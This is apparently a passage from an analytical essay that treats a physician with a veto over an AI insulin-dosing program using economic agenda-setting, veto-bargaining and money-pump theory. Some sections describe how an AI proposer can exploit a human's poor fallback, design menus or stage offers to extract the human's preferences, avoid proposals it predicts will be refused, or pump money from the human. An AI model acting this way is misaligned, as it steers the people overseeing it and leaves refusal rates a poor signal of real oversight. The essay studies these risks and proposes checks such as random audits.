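The human's result also depends on how bad the status quo is. A status quo of −2 leads to about 2, one of −6 leads to about 6, and anything below −8 leads to 8. Romer and Rosenthal's example is a highway department that wants to replace a bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend on the new one before voters would rather keep the old one. In a standard cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge that is worth building doesn't depend on how good the old one was.

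From this they concluded, surprisingly, that most voters may be better off if the agency can impose some tax without their approval than if every tax needs it. If every tax needs approval, a refusal means no tax and no service, and the agency can use that threat to pass a very large budget. For the same reason, they doubted a reform popular in the 1970s, under which the budgets of federal programmes would fall to zero unless Congress renewed them. This would strengthen any agency whose programme nobody wants to lose.

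The same reasoning applies to the ward. If refusing a recommendation leaves the patient on a decent regimen, the program has little influence over the treatment. But if every prescription lapses each morning and refusing means the patient gets no insulin until someone works out a dose by hand, a busy physician will accept nearly anything. A hospital might introduce such a rule to make sure physicians look at every case, but it would weaken the veto.

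Suppose the patient in the example is already on a fifth regimen, R, which the physician values at 2.5 and the program scores at 1. The physician will now refuse A, so the program's best acceptable option is B, the physician's favourite. The physician gets B only because R is a good fallback.

Romer and Rosenthal proposed a test but had not yet run it. In Oregon, a school district could levy a certain amount without a vote. The amount started from a base related to the district's spending in 1916 and grew by 6% a year, so by 1978 it was about 37 times the base. Some districts had a base of zero, so they could levy nothing without a vote. If boards control the agenda, districts with low bases should spend more than otherwise similar districts with high ones.

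### One chooser with a status quo

In their 2005 theory of status quo bias, Masatlioglu and Ok derived a rule for one person that is nearly the same as the rule for an AI that proposes and a human who refuses, even though the latter looks like a bargain between two parties. Their *A Canonical Model of Choice with Initial Endowments* (2013) gives simpler axioms that are equivalent when there are finitely many options.

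Their chooser judges options by several criteria. If there is a status quo, the chooser discards everything that does worse than it on any criterion, then takes whichever remaining option has the highest total. If nothing else survives, the chooser keeps the status quo. Without a status quo, the chooser simply takes the option with the highest total. Leaving ties aside, a person's choices fit this description exactly when they meet three conditions:

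- As long as the status quo is the same, removing options that the person wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the choice.
- If the person would leave x for y, they would also choose y over x with no status quo, and once they had y they would not leave it for anything else on the same list.
- If the person would leave the status quo for any other option on the list, it has no effect on which one they choose.

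If the two columns of the example are the criteria, then starting from Q, all three new regimens pass on both. A has the highest total, so this chooser picks A, as the pair does. Without A, the chooser would pick B, with a total of 5, while the pair would get A-minus. The physician's column counts toward the totals, so it affects the chooser's choice among the acceptable regimens, but it has no effect on that choice under the pair's rule.

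A more general version of the theorem fits the pair better. In that version, the status quo determines which options are admissible, and some utility function picks among them. For the pair, the admissible options are those the physician accepts, and the AI picks the one it scores highest. If we also assume that the AI's top recommendation goes through whenever there is no status quo, the pair meets all three conditions.

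So the pair is coherent while the status quo is fixed. For patients who start on Q, it follows the program's ranking, choosing A if available, otherwise A-minus, and otherwise B. An observer who saw only these patients would conclude that the pair maximises time in range, and would see no evidence of the physician's preferences.

The third condition explains why. Masatlioglu and Ok illustrate it with someone choosing between a job in Boston and a job in San Diego, who will be homeless if they decline both. Homelessness is so bad that it has no bearing on which job they take. (In one experiment the two economists mention, between 75% and 85% of subjects met the third condition, depending on the treatment.) Q is the equivalent of homelessness for the physician, who would accept anything instead, so having a veto makes no difference to the choice.

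When patients start on B, the pair keeps them on B whatever else is available, so an observer would conclude that B is its favourite. The members and the regimens are the same as before, but no single utility function describes the pair's choices for both groups of patients.

The status quo changes every time the pair accepts a proposal. Bossert and Suzumura (2007) note that when choices follow one another, the option selected at one stage is a natural reference point for the next. Masatlioglu and Ok's chooser never cycles, because it leaves the status quo only for something with a higher overall value. But to predict what the pair will choose, one has to know its current status quo as well as what it values.

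### Refusing good offers

The physician doesn't have to accept A. Both members would gain from moving to B, so if the program expected the physician to keep refusing A, it would get a higher score by recommending B.

This departs from the myopic veto rule, because the physician refuses something they prefer to the present regimen. The patient spends some extra days on Q as a result. Refusals also become harder to interpret, because an observer who saw the pair stay on Q might conclude that the pair had a preference gap between Q and A, even though both members prefer A.

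Holding out works only if the program responds to it. A program that repeats the same calculation every morning will recommend A forever, so the physician might as well accept it on the first day. If the program instead learns about the physician from each refusal, holding out can succeed or fail, as *Sequential Veto Bargaining with Incomplete Information* (Ali, Kartik and Kleiner, 2022) shows. The paper begins with a message in which President Obama vetoed a bill and promised to sign it if Congress addressed his concerns. In the paper's model, a proposer can keep making offers indefinitely but doesn't know the ideal point of the person with the veto. Both sides are patient, so neither loses much by waiting.

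Sometimes the proposer starts with demanding offers but retreats so fast that a person who holds out with the veto ends up close to their own ideal, unless that ideal is extreme. The economist Ronald Coase described the same effect in 1972 for a seller who can't promise to keep the price high. Buyers who expect the price to fall will wait, so the seller has to cut it almost at once.

But the proposer may be able to avoid this through what Ali and colleagues call leapfrogging. Suppose that on a new line the status quo is 0 and the AI's score is highest at 10. The human's ideal is either 4 or 6, and the AI doesn't know which. A human at 4 prefers anything between 0 and 8 to the status quo, while a human at 6 prefers even 10 to the status quo. But the human at 6 would rather have 8 than 10, and so has a reason to refuse 10 and pass for a human at 4.

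The AI can deal with this by first offering slightly less than 2. A human whose ideal is 4 accepts, because the offer is closer to 4 than the status quo is and the next offer will be 10, which would not benefit them. A human whose ideal is 6 refuses, because getting 10 in the next round is at least as good for them. The AI can infer from the refusal that the human's ideal is 6, so it offers 10 from then on. The human accepts because they can no longer pretend to have a different ideal.

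Leapfrogging is risky for the AI, which gets only about 2 if the human's ideal turns out to be 4. It beats offering 8 to everyone only if the AI is more than 75% sure that the ideal is 6. Ali and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a patient proposer can do about as well by leapfrogging as one who could commit to a schedule of offers in advance.

The same situation can have either kind of outcome, depending on what each side expects of the other. Ali and colleagues attribute this to norms. Under a norm that favours the person with the veto, a proposer can do worse with many offers than with a single take-it-or-leave-it one. A hospital could try to create such a norm, perhaps by telling physicians to send back any recommendation that is merely acceptable. Whether that would work on a real program depends on how its developers made it respond to refusals, which we can't learn from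 the theory.

### Asking for a menu

The physician could instead ask for several recommendations at once. If the program must list every regimen that both members prefer to Q, the physician sees B and picks it.

A shorter list may not help. If the program shows only its top two regimens, A and A-minus, the physician picks A, just as if there had been no menu. A-minus takes up a place on the list although neither member would choose it over A. The physician gets B only if the program shows three regimens, or if it leaves out any regimen that is worse for both members than another on the list.

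The length of the menu therefore determines how much the AI decides. An AI that offers only one item is an agenda setter. If it lists every option, with a forecast for each, it is again the oracle whose user does all the choosing.

An AI that is free to design the menu can also use it against the human. On the line where the human's ideal is either 4 or 6, the AI could offer a menu of two options, 10 and a point just under 2. A human at 4 would take the lower option and a human at 6 would take 10, so the AI would get the same outcomes as leapfrogging, without the delay.

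Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) look at menus from the human's side in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm ranks a set of items and shows the top few, and the human picks one. Both the algorithm's ranking and the human's contain some random error, so the human doesn't always recognise what they would like best. They ask whether an algorithm whose preferences differ from the human's is always worse for the human than one that shares them.

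The human and the AI are not a committee with incomplete preferences. Suppose Alice has three routes home and likes them in the order 1, 2, 3, but one time in ten she mistakes route 2 for the best. Choosing alone, she takes route 1 90% of the time. Now suppose a map program chooses which routes she sees, and shows her only 1 and 3. Its ranking differs from hers, since it puts her worst route above her second-best. But she never confuses 1 with 3, so she now takes route 1 every time.

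Song and colleagues prove a general version, in which two items are swapped in the ranking of an algorithm that agrees with the human. The swap makes the human better off if those are the two items they value least, and worse off if it moves their favourite below something they value less. When only the favourite has any value, the best algorithm ranks it first and the other items in the reverse of the human's order, so that the favourite appears beside options the human is unlikely to mistake for it. The worst algorithm keeps the other items in the human's order and puts the favourite last.

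The dosing program disagrees with the physician in the harmful way. The physician's order is B, A, A-minus, Q, and the program's is A, A-minus, B, Q. If only B had any value for the physician, the program would be one swap away from the worst possible ranking. The harm therefore depends much more on where a program and a physician disagree than on how often. Two programs could differ from the physician on the same number of comparisons, and one could be harmless or even useful while the other hid the best treatment.

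If 99% of the physicians using a program want one thing and 1% want the opposite, the menu with the highest average benefit suits the majority, and the rest may do worse than they would without the program. Song and colleagues show that adding some randomness to the menu can sometimes make every group better off than having no program, in cases where a more accurate program fails to do so. Most users lose little from an occasional unusual item because they can ignore it, and it helps the few who were looking for it. In the running example, a program that sometimes showed B by chance would suit the physician better than one that never made a mistake about its own score.

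These results are mostly theorems, supported by simulations. They also assume that the human picks one of the options offered, whereas a physician can reject them all.

### Predicted vetoes

In Romer and Rosenthal's model, the setter knows the voters' preferences and so never proposes a budget they would reject. Similarly, an AI that can predict refusals will rarely be refused.

In the earlier example, the human's ideal is at 0, the AI's is at 8, and the status quo is at −6. The AI proposes 5.9 and the human accepts, although the human would have preferred 0 and almost all the benefit goes to the AI's score. If the same thing happened with a thousand patients, the records would show a thousand proposals and no refusals, which would look like perfect agreement.

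Besides real agreement and a human who signs everything, a low refusal rate could therefore mean that the AI is leaving out whatever the human would refuse. The Shanghai program worked from patients' data, so this is probably not why the physicians there refused so little. It would be a more plausible explanation if developers had rewarded the program for every recommendation that a physician accepted, because such training could teach it to recommend what physicians will accept, even if nobody intended it.

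A high refusal rate, like the one for Claude Code's plans, is ambiguous too. It might mean that the tool is bad at predicting what users want, or that refusing takes little effort and users expect a better plan next time.

If the AI perfectly predicted which regimens the physician would refuse, a clinic could abolish the physician's review and patients would get the same regimens. The veto affects the result by limiting what the AI proposes, even if no one uses it. But the clinic couldn't know whether the predictions were still accurate unless physicians kept reviewing at least some cases.

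Looking at what the AI didn't propose is a more useful way to find out how much it is deciding. A clinic could occasionally show physicians a few randomly chosen acceptable regimens that the program had passed over, and count how often they prefer one of those to its proposal. In the running example, B would soon appear and the physician would choose it.

Romer and Rosenthal's test for Oregon would also work here. If the program is exploiting bad fallbacks, physicians whose patients start on poor regimens should accept treatments further from what they consider ideal than physicians whose patients start on good ones. The clinic would have to compare patients with the same medical needs, since a patient's present regimen can be a good reason to recommend a different treatment.

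## Can the pair be money-pumped?

Suppose a supplier tries to money-pump the clinic, as the dean did to the candidate. The supplier sells what each regimen requires and charges $20 for every switch, hoping to lead the patient through several regimens and back to the first.

If the physician and the program follow the myopic veto rule, the supplier will fail. As before, let h(x) be the human's utility for a state x, and s(x) the AI's score. The pair moves from x to y only if h(y) > h(x) and s(y) > s(x). A series of accepted changes from x₀ to xₙ therefore gives

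h(x₀) < h(x₁) < … < h(xₙ)

and the scores rise in the same way. If the pair came back to a state it had left, that state would need a higher utility than itself. So no state ever recurs.

To account for the fees, we can count money as part of the state, so that "A" and "A with the clinic $20 poorer" are different states. The supplier wants to move the pair from A to the poorer version of A. But the physician accepts only changes that lead to states they value more, and a physician who cares at all about the clinic's money values the poorer version less, so they must refuse at some step. The program blocks the pump even if its score ignores money, because A then has the same score with or without the fee, and a score that rises at every step can't return to its starting value.

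The supplier can still make up to two sales, and the clinic gets something for its money each time. The clinic might pay to move from Q to A-minus, and again from A-minus to A, if the physician thinks each improvement is worth $20.

The proof holds even if the pair doesn't know which offers are coming and the supplier knows both rankings. But it assumes that the rankings stay the same.

### One consistent member is enough

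Even if the physician's preferences run in a circle, as the candidate's did, the pair can't be money-pumped as long as the program's don't. Both members must prefer each new state to the one before, so a member without circular preferences would refuse at least one step in any circle. The pair can therefore go in circles only if both members' preferences contain the same circle.

An AI that selects by a fixed numerical score can't have cyclic preferences, because the score has to rise at every step. The supplier therefore can't money-pump the physician, however confused the physician may be. The same is true of the clinic when a night physician with different preferences takes over. This protection would be lost if the developers changed the score on the same day.

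It also depends on the strict form of the veto. In Wentworth's committee, a member who is indifferent lets a change through. Suppose three injection pens, red, blue and green, deliver insulin equally well. The physician prefers red to blue, blue to green, and green to red. The program scores each pen only by predicted time in range, so all three score the same and money doesn't affect the score. If the program allows any change that doesn't lower its score, the supplier can swap red for green, green for blue and blue for red, charging a fee each time, until the clinic has no money left. Under the myopic veto rule, the program would block the first swap because the score doesn't rise.

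### When the AI collects the fee

So far an outsider has been making the offers. Now suppose the program belongs to the supplier, and its score is the money the supplier receives. The human still has circular preferences about pens and will pay 1 for each swap.

| | Pen | Human's money | AI's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Red | 10 | 0 |
| After one swap | Green | 9 | 1 |
| After two swaps | Blue | 8 | 2 |
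| After three swaps | Red | 7 | 3 |

The human wants every swap and the AI's score rises every time, so all three changes pass the veto. The human ends up with the same pen and 3 less.

This doesn't contradict the proof, because the money has moved and so no state has recurred. The human and the AI still have 10 between them. The pair has a preference gap between the first row and the last, since the human prefers the first and the AI's score is higher in the last. So the pair has lost nothing by its own preferences, but one member has pumped the other.

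A veto only guarantees that the human prefers each change at the moment of accepting it. This stops anyone, including the AI, from leading them to something they like less than what they started with, but only if their preferences contain no cycle.

Knowing the offers in advance doesn't necessarily help either, as Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020) show in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*. In their kind of pump, the AI would tell a human with the red pen about three offers. The human can first pay 1 to keep the red pen and get no further offers. If they decline, the AI will offer to swap the red pen for the blue one, and if they decline that too, it will offer to swap it for the green one.

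The human reasons backwards from the last offer, where they would take green because they prefer it to red. Declining the second offer would therefore leave them with green, and they prefer blue, so they would take blue. This means that declining the first offer would leave them with blue. They would rather pay 1 and have the red pen than have the blue pen, so they pay. They could have kept the red pen without paying by declining all three offers.

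### A gain that both members miss

Suppose a physician and a program have the consistent rankings from the running example. Their patient is on A-minus, and the insurer pays for A only if the patient has tried B first. The clinic can swap A-minus for B and then B for A, but it can't swap A-minus for A directly.

The program won't recommend a move from A-minus to B, so the patient stays on A-minus. A-minus is worth 1 to the physician and scores 3 for the program, while A is worth 2 and scores 4. Both members are therefore 1 lower than they would be with A. Even if the program had recommended B, the physician would then have refused A, because the physician prefers B.

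Decision theorists call this a single-sweetening case, because the last option is a slightly better version of the first. Nobody has made money from the pair or forced it to do anything. It is unexploitable, as Wentworth said such committees would be, but it isn't opportunistic, because it passes up a sure gain. According to Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell later argued that incomplete preferences lead agents into strategies that are worse for them than others available.

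### Crossing gaps freely

The pair missed this gain because it never switches between options that its members rank differently. Suppose the clinic drops the veto and makes any change that at least one member wants. The patient then moves from A-minus to B, which the physician wants, and from B to A, which the program wants.

But the new rule does harm if the patient starts on A and the offers are B and then A-minus. The physician moves the patient to B, raising the physician's utility from 2 to 3. The program then moves the patient to A-minus, raising its score from 2 to 3. The physician's utility and the program's score are then both 1 lower than at the start.

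| Rule | Start on A, then offers of B and A-minus | Start on A-minus, then offers of B and A |
|---|---|---|
| Both members must gain | Stays on A | Stays on A-minus |
| One member's gain is enough | Ends on A-minus | Ends on A |

The philosopher Ruth Chang described the harmful sequence in 1997, and *Money-Pump Arguments* calls it the Single-Souring Money Pump. A souring is a version of an option that is worse in some way the agent cares about and better in none. The pump isn't forcing, because an agent with a gap between two options can always keep the one it has. Gustafsson admits that it is a poor way to make money, because the victim might stop at B, in which case the exploiter would only have traded one thing for another.

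One could describe a pair that crosses gaps freely as indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-minus. Its preferences would then be complete but not transitive. In a similar example from Gustafsson, someone can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two in their coffee, or between two and three, but can tell one from three and prefers three. If they swap whenever they notice no difference, a trader could lead them from three lumps down to one and then charge them to go back.

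So calling the gaps ties doesn't make the pair more rational. In *Small amendment arguments*, Van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) examine arguments that use small changes, like the one from A-minus to A, to show that preferences are incomplete. They conclude that these arguments need not reveal a problem for rational choice, and add that one could argue the problem arises only if the preferences are complete.

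### Does any theorem require completeness?

The pair misses a gain under the veto rule and risks a loss under the looser one. An expected utility maximiser that knew all the offers would avoid both, so perhaps a capable pair would have to fill in its missing preferences. The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem shows this, although writers on AI risk often cite "coherence theorems" as if one did.

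Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't mention losses. Neither does Leonard Savage's similar theorem, which also derives the agent's probabilities from their preferences. Dutch book theorems do concern sure losses, but those losses come from betting on inconsistent probabilities, and the theorems don't require an agent to have a preference between A and B.

The complete class theorem comes closest. Roughly, it shows that a policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if and only if no other policy does at least as well in every circumstance and better in some. But the theorem assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive, so it gives no reason to think they must be.

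Under suitable assumptions, one can prove that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cycles in its preferences. But an agent can have no cycles and still not maximise expected utility, as the pair of physician and program shows. The case for completeness therefore has to rest on an argument whose premises people can reasonably dispute.

### Gustafsson's case for completeness

The most developed argument of this kind is in *Money-Pump Arguments*. It starts from the sequence of choices from A to B to A-minus. Someone who follows it, knowing all the offers in advance, ends up with A-minus when they could have kept A, which Gustafsson takes to be irrational. If their preferences are rational but the sequence isn't, at least one of the two choices must be irrational.

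Gustafsson argues that the mistake can't be choosing A-minus over B. By then A is no longer available, only the options still open should matter, and the person doesn't prefer B to A-minus. So the mistake must have been leaving A. Gustafsson adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person actually does next, so leaving A for a choice between B and A-minus is irrational even for someone who would then have kept B.

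This gives the precautionary rule that an agent should not give up an option to face a choice between a worse version of it and another option, unless the agent would prefer that other option to the worse version. An agent who follows this rule keeps A and escapes the Single-Souring Money Pump, but Gustafsson then builds a forcing pump that works because the agent follows the rule.

We need two more regimens. A-minus-minus is A with every dose an hour late, worth 0.5 to the physician and with a score of 2.5. B-minus is B with every dose half an hour late, worth 2.5 and with a score of 1.5. The patient is on A, and an outsider makes up to four offers, stopping as soon as the pair accepts one:

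1. A-minus
2. A-minus-minus
3. B
4. B-minus

Suppose the pair works backwards from the fourth offer and uses the rule of precaution. It has a gap between A and B-minus, so at the fourth offer it might choose either. Declining B at the third offer would risk B-minus, so precaution requires the pair to accept B. The second offer is then a choice between A-minus-minus and B. The pair has a gap there too, so it might choose either. Declining A-minus at the first offer would risk A-minus-minus, so precaution requires the pair to accept A-minus. The patient ends up on A-minus, when the pair could have kept the patient on A by declining all four offers.

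For the pump to work on everyone with incomplete preferences, Gustafsson has to assume that a gap that survives a small worsening of one option also survives some small worsening of the other. The numbers here satisfy that assumption, but the pump doesn't work on a pair that follows the myopic veto rule. A-minus and A-minus-minus are worse than A for both members, and B and B-minus would lower the program's score, so the pair declines all four offers. The pump only works on someone who can't rule out making a bad choice later, and this pair can, because it always keeps what it has when there is a gap.

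Gustafsson considers a similar reply, in which a person plans to keep A and sticks to the plan unless they come to prefer something else. Gustafsson concedes that the argument for completeness would fail if rationality required people to stick to plans in this way, but doesn't think rationality requires this. The person planned to avoid B-minus because B was available and better. At the fourth offer B is gone, and they don't prefer A to B-minus, so it is hard to see why switching would be irrational.

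Perhaps switching at the fourth offer would not be irrational. But the coherence argument is a prediction about what capable systems will do, and a pair that reliably keeps A at that offer loses nothing. Gustafsson also counts preferences as irrational if they would force a loss in any possible situation, however unlikely. That may be a good standard for rationality, but real systems are under pressure only from situations they might meet.

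The post *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* objects that Gustafsson's agents seem to have no memory and treat each choice as their last. The second objection doesn't apply to the pump with three pens, whose victim plans to the end. The objection about memory is fairer here. A person who has moved to B may well remember A, but on Gustafsson's view the memory shouldn't affect what they do next.

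Rabinowicz offered a counterexample that fits the ward. Someone is undecided between two rankings. One puts B first, then A, then A-minus, as the physician does. The other puts A first, then A-minus, then B, as the program does. Moving from A to B is reasonable on the physician's ranking, and moving from B to A-minus is reasonable on the program's. Only the whole sequence is irrational, because both rankings put A above A-minus. Gustafsson replies that a ban on the sequence is useless, because people make one choice at a time and could never use the ban to work out which choice to avoid.

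A hospital could still make such a ban useful by having its software check each new recommendation against a list of regimens the patient has given up. The software would block A-minus because A is on the list. Gustafsson would object that using the list takes a sunk cost into account. But the pair has no preference between B and A-minus, so it doesn't give up a preferred option by following the list.

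### Never choosing worse than what you turned down

This is essentially Thornley's reply to Gustafsson. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) summarises Thornley as saying that agents can avoid the pump by never accepting an offer they like less than an option they previously turned down. If the pair swaps A for B, it has turned down A, so it will refuse A-minus and stay on B.

Thornley also shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive, the agent knows which offers are coming, and it can work backwards from later choices to earlier ones. Suppose the agent turned down A to reach a choice between B and C, and the policy rules out B because B is worse than A. The policy would go against the agent's preferences only if C were worse than B. But then B and C would both be worse than A, and an agent that foresaw this choice wouldn't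 have turned down A.

The policy depends heavily on the assumption about coming offers. Suppose the clinic swaps A for B, and then the supply of B unexpectedly runs out, leaving only A-minus and Q. The policy rules out both because they are worse than A, which the pair has turned down. The patient has to have one of them, so the clinic would have to suspend the policy to choose the better one.

The policy also doesn't prevent the missed gain. A pair that stays on A-minus has turned down B, but it doesn't prefer B to A-minus. To see what is wrong with staying, the pair would have to look ahead to A.

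### Dynamic Strong Maximality

Petersen combines looking back with looking ahead in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. The rule, called Dynamic Strong Maximality, applies to plans rather than single choices. For preferences like the pair's, it permits a plan if it meets two conditions:

- No plan that is still available has a better result.
- No other plan that meets the first condition was a better choice earlier on.

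If the patient is on A-minus and can reach A through B, there are three plans: stay on A-minus, move to B and stop, or go through B to A. The rule excludes staying, because A beats A-minus, but permits the other two.

If the patient starts on A and the offers are B and then A-minus, the rule excludes the plan that ends on A-minus. Suppose the pair moves to B and then reconsiders. Neither B nor A-minus beats the other, so both meet the first condition. But at the start, when A was still available, B was an acceptable option to end on and A-minus wasn't, so the second condition keeps the patient on B.

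Unlike Thornley's policy, the second condition only breaks ties between plans that are still acceptable. If the supply of B runs out and only A-minus and Q remain, the rule permits A-minus because it is better than Q, even though the pair once gave up A.

The "strong" in the name refers to a rule that the philosopher Richard Bradley (2015) proposed in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* for preferences that may not be transitive. Bradley's example is a teacher who compares students by ranges of marks in maths and English, and treats overlapping ranges as equal. Ann ranks above Bob because she is clearly better at maths and their English ranges overlap. Bob and Carol rank equally because each is better at one subject. Ann and Carol overlap in both subjects, and the teacher leaves them unranked. If the teacher has to choose one of the three, Bradley's rule first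 removes Bob because he ranks below Ann. It then removes Carol because she ranks equally with Bob, leaving Ann. If preferences are transitive, as the pair's are, the second step makes no difference.

Petersen requires that no cycle of "at least as good as" preferences include a strict preference. The coffee drinker who swaps two lumps for one fails this test. According to Bradley, the gaps in a set of preferences can be filled in to give a complete, transitive ranking if and only if the preferences pass it.

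The main results cover different kinds of pump:

| Result | Pumps covered | How the agent chooses | Further assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 1 | Forcing | One step at a time, by Bradley's rule | Certainty |
| Proposition 2 | Non-forcing | Plans afresh at every step, by Petersen's rule | Certainty |
| Proposition 3 | Non-forcing | As in Proposition 2 | Uncertainty, stable preferences, and chances that don't depend on later plans |
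| Proposition 5 | Non-forcing | Works backwards from the last choice, by Petersen's rule | Certainty |
| Proposition 6 | Non-forcing | As in Proposition 5 | Uncertainty and stable preferences |

Proposition 1 is close to the proof at the start of this section and needs no foresight. Propositions 2, 3, 5 and 6 show that the agent never follows a plan when a better one was available. In the uncertain cases, the agent must also value a plan by weighing its possible results. Proposition 4 shows that agents who work backwards with Bradley's rule alone can still miss a gain or accept a loss, because at each choice they compare only the options that remain.

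These results answer Gustafsson's argument as far as behaviour is concerned, because they show that an agent can keep its preference gaps and avoid both kinds of pump without ever choosing something it likes less than an available alternative. To refute the argument about rationality, they would have to prove that ignoring the past is irrational, and they don't. If the argument for completeness fails, Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, continuity and independence are affected too, since *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* notes that they use completeness. The pump against circular preferences doesn't need it.

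One commenter on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* was uneasy about the rule's behavior in the single-sweetening case. The pair has a preferential gap between A-minus and B, but it always switches from A-minus to B because of the prospect of getting A later. A veto under this rule therefore doesn't always protect the status quo when the members disagree about the next step.

### What would the human and the AI have to do?

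Petersen's results are about a single agent whose preferences have gaps, and Petersen notes in reply to another comment that a group built from several agents is different. On the ward, the rule permits the pair to go from A-minus to B and stop there. A single agent with a gap between the two wouldn't mind, but the program's score would fall from 3 to 2. If the program expects the physician to stop at B, it has no reason to recommend the first step.

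The physician and the program would have to approve the whole plan at once to get the gain. Both prefer A to A-minus, so both would approve a plan that goes through B to A. People already approve whole plans when they use a tool like Claude Code. But the physician would have to give up the right to refuse the second step, because once the patient is on B, the physician would rather stay there.

The risk can also fall on the human. Suppose the patient is on B, and an improved version, B-plus, is worth 4 to the physician and has a score of 3. The insurer pays for B-plus only if the patient has tried A first. Both members prefer B-plus to B, so both approve the plan to switch to A and then to B-plus. But if the program still judges each step by its score, it will stop at A, which has a score of 4. The physician is left with a regimen worth 2 instead of 3, and the program won't recommend going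 back to B.

Holding both members to the plan creates a medical problem, since a physician has to be able to stop if the patient reacts badly. One solution would be to let either member cancel the plan, but only by returning the patient to the original regimen. A physician who cancelled at B would then get A-minus, worth 1, and so would have only medical reasons to cancel. This works only if the clinic can undo the first step. The rule is also a small contract between the members, and enough such contracts might leave the pair with no gaps in its preferences.

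The pair would also need a record of what it had turned down. The record would have to include options the patient gave up by switching as well as recommendations that were refused, because a patient who moves from A to B has given up A without anyone refusing it. The record would matter most when a new physician took over and didn't know that A had been available. The clinic would also have to decide when old entries expire, since a regimen that was better last year may not suit the patient now. Such a record narrows what the pair may do later, although Petersen proves that there are limits to how far it can fill in the pair's preferences.

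Finally, the members would need to know which offers were coming. If nobody could have known that the insurer would pay for A after B, staying on A-minus was bad luck and doesn't show a fault in the pair's preferences. Even with full information, comparing every possible plan may take too much computation. Expected utility maximisers have the same difficulty. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* cites a 2022 result by Camara that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can compute fully rational choices in a reasonable time.

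On the ward, the program makes most of the offers, so the physician can learn about later ones only if the program shows what it will recommend. A physician who accepts A in the hope of getting B-plus relies on that forecast. Before approving such a plan, the physician would want to know whether the program had completed similar plans for other patients when the last step lowered its score.

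## Would the human and the AI gain by agreeing on one ranking?

A pair that keeps both vetoes can pass up gains that both members want, as it did when the insurer would pay for A only after B. Wentworth came to see this as a serious problem for the committee model. In *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), Wentworth and David Lorell argue against Wentworth's 2019 essay. They claim that members who can make binding agreements gain by giving up some of their vetoes, and that once they have made every agreement worth making, the committee acts like a single utility maximiser.

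### Which gaps the argument is about

Wentworth and Lorell call an agent's preferences strongly incomplete if, for some three options, the agent prefers one to another but has no preference between the third and either of them. The pair's preferences fit this definition, because the pair prefers A to A-minus but has no preference between B and either one.

Without such a trio, a utility function can represent the pair's preferences even if they are incomplete. Suppose the pair has no preference between X and Y, and none between Y and Z. If it preferred either X or Z to the other, the three would form such a trio, so it has no preference between X and Z either. A lack of preference therefore carries over from one comparison to the next, as ties do. We can group the options between which the pair has no preference, rank the groups, and give every option in a group the same number, with higher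 numbers for preferred groups. These numbers fit all the pair's preferences. The pair might refuse to swap two options in the same group when an indifferent agent might agree, but it loses nothing by refusing.

So Wentworth and Lorell only need to show that a committee gains by getting rid of its trios.

### A deal over ninety patients

Suppose the clinic expects to see 90 patients whose regimen could change. Thirty are on A-minus and could move to B, and the other sixty are on B and could move to A. Under the myopic veto rule, nobody moves. The program doesn't recommend B for the thirty, because each move would lower its score from 3 to 2. The physician, who values B at 3 and A at 2, refuses A for the sixty.

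Until now, only the order of the numbers within each column of the original table mattered. To add up gains over many patients, we must assume that the numbers were measured with gambles, so that a rise from 1 to 3 offsets two falls from 3 to 2. Even then, a unit of the human's utility isn't comparable to a unit of the AI's score.

| What the pair does | Patients on A-minus | Patients on A | Patients on B | Human's gain | AI's gain |
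|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps both vetoes | 30 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Drops both vetoes | 0 | 60 | 30 | 0 | 90 |
| Allows all moves to B and half the moves to A | 0 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

If the members simply drop their vetoes, the physician gains 2 on each of thirty patients and loses 1 on each of sixty. The physician's net gain is zero, so the physician has no reason to agree. The program loses 30 and gains 120, for a net gain of 90.

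In the last row, a coin toss decides whether each of the sixty patients moves to A. On average thirty do, and thirty others have moved to B, so there are still sixty patients on B. The only change in the totals is that thirty patients are on A instead of A-minus, and both members prefer A. The deal would benefit both members even if the physician liked B ten times as much, because the number of patients on B stays the same.

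In *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, Wentworth restates the argument in terms of probabilities. Before knowing which offers will come, the agent commits to accepting both kinds of swap at rates that keep the probability of B the same and shift some probability from A-minus to A. The members can do this for every trio, and when no trios remain, some utility function fits the committee's choices.

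In the example, the function is twice the physician's utility plus the AI's score. A and B both get 8, A-minus gets 5 and Q gets 0. A pair that maximised this total would always move patients from A-minus to B and would be indifferent between A and B. It would have a preference in five of its six comparisons and a tie in the sixth, whereas the original pair had a preference in four.

However, the members will agree to fill a gap only if both would benefit, which depends on the offers they expect. If no patient could ever move from A-minus to B, the physician would get nothing in return for allowing moves to A, and the gap would remain.

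### Would competent members find such deals?

The AI safety researcher Nate Soares had pressed a similar point on Wentworth in an earlier conversation, which Soares later wrote up in a stylised form. Wentworth's example was a market. Traders with vetoes are hard to exploit, but the market as a whole passes up certain gains. Suppose someone offers a market these two trades:

- Alice loses 1 pepper and Bob gains 2 mushrooms.
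- Alice gains 3 peppers and Bob loses 2 mushrooms.

Alice blocks one and Bob blocks the other. If they had accepted both, Alice would have gained 2 peppers and Bob would have been no worse off. Wentworth took this to show that a group of agents isn't itself an agent.

Soares answered that Alice and Bob, if they are clever and want peppers, will accept both trades, and then Alice will give Bob a pepper. They can still make a deal if side payments are forbidden. Suppose a coin toss decides whether they are offered a trade in which Alice gains $1,000,000 and Bob loses $1, or one with the roles reversed. They can agree before the toss to accept whichever offer comes. The deal on the ward is of this second kind, since a physician can't make side payments to a dosing program.

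Wentworth replied that the pancreas and the thalamus, a part of the brain, will not start making side deals over energy, and that real financial markets consist of traders who coordinate badly. Soares accepted this as a description. Soares thought that many existing systems are worse at taking sure gains than at avoiding money pumps, but that a very capable AI would take those gains.

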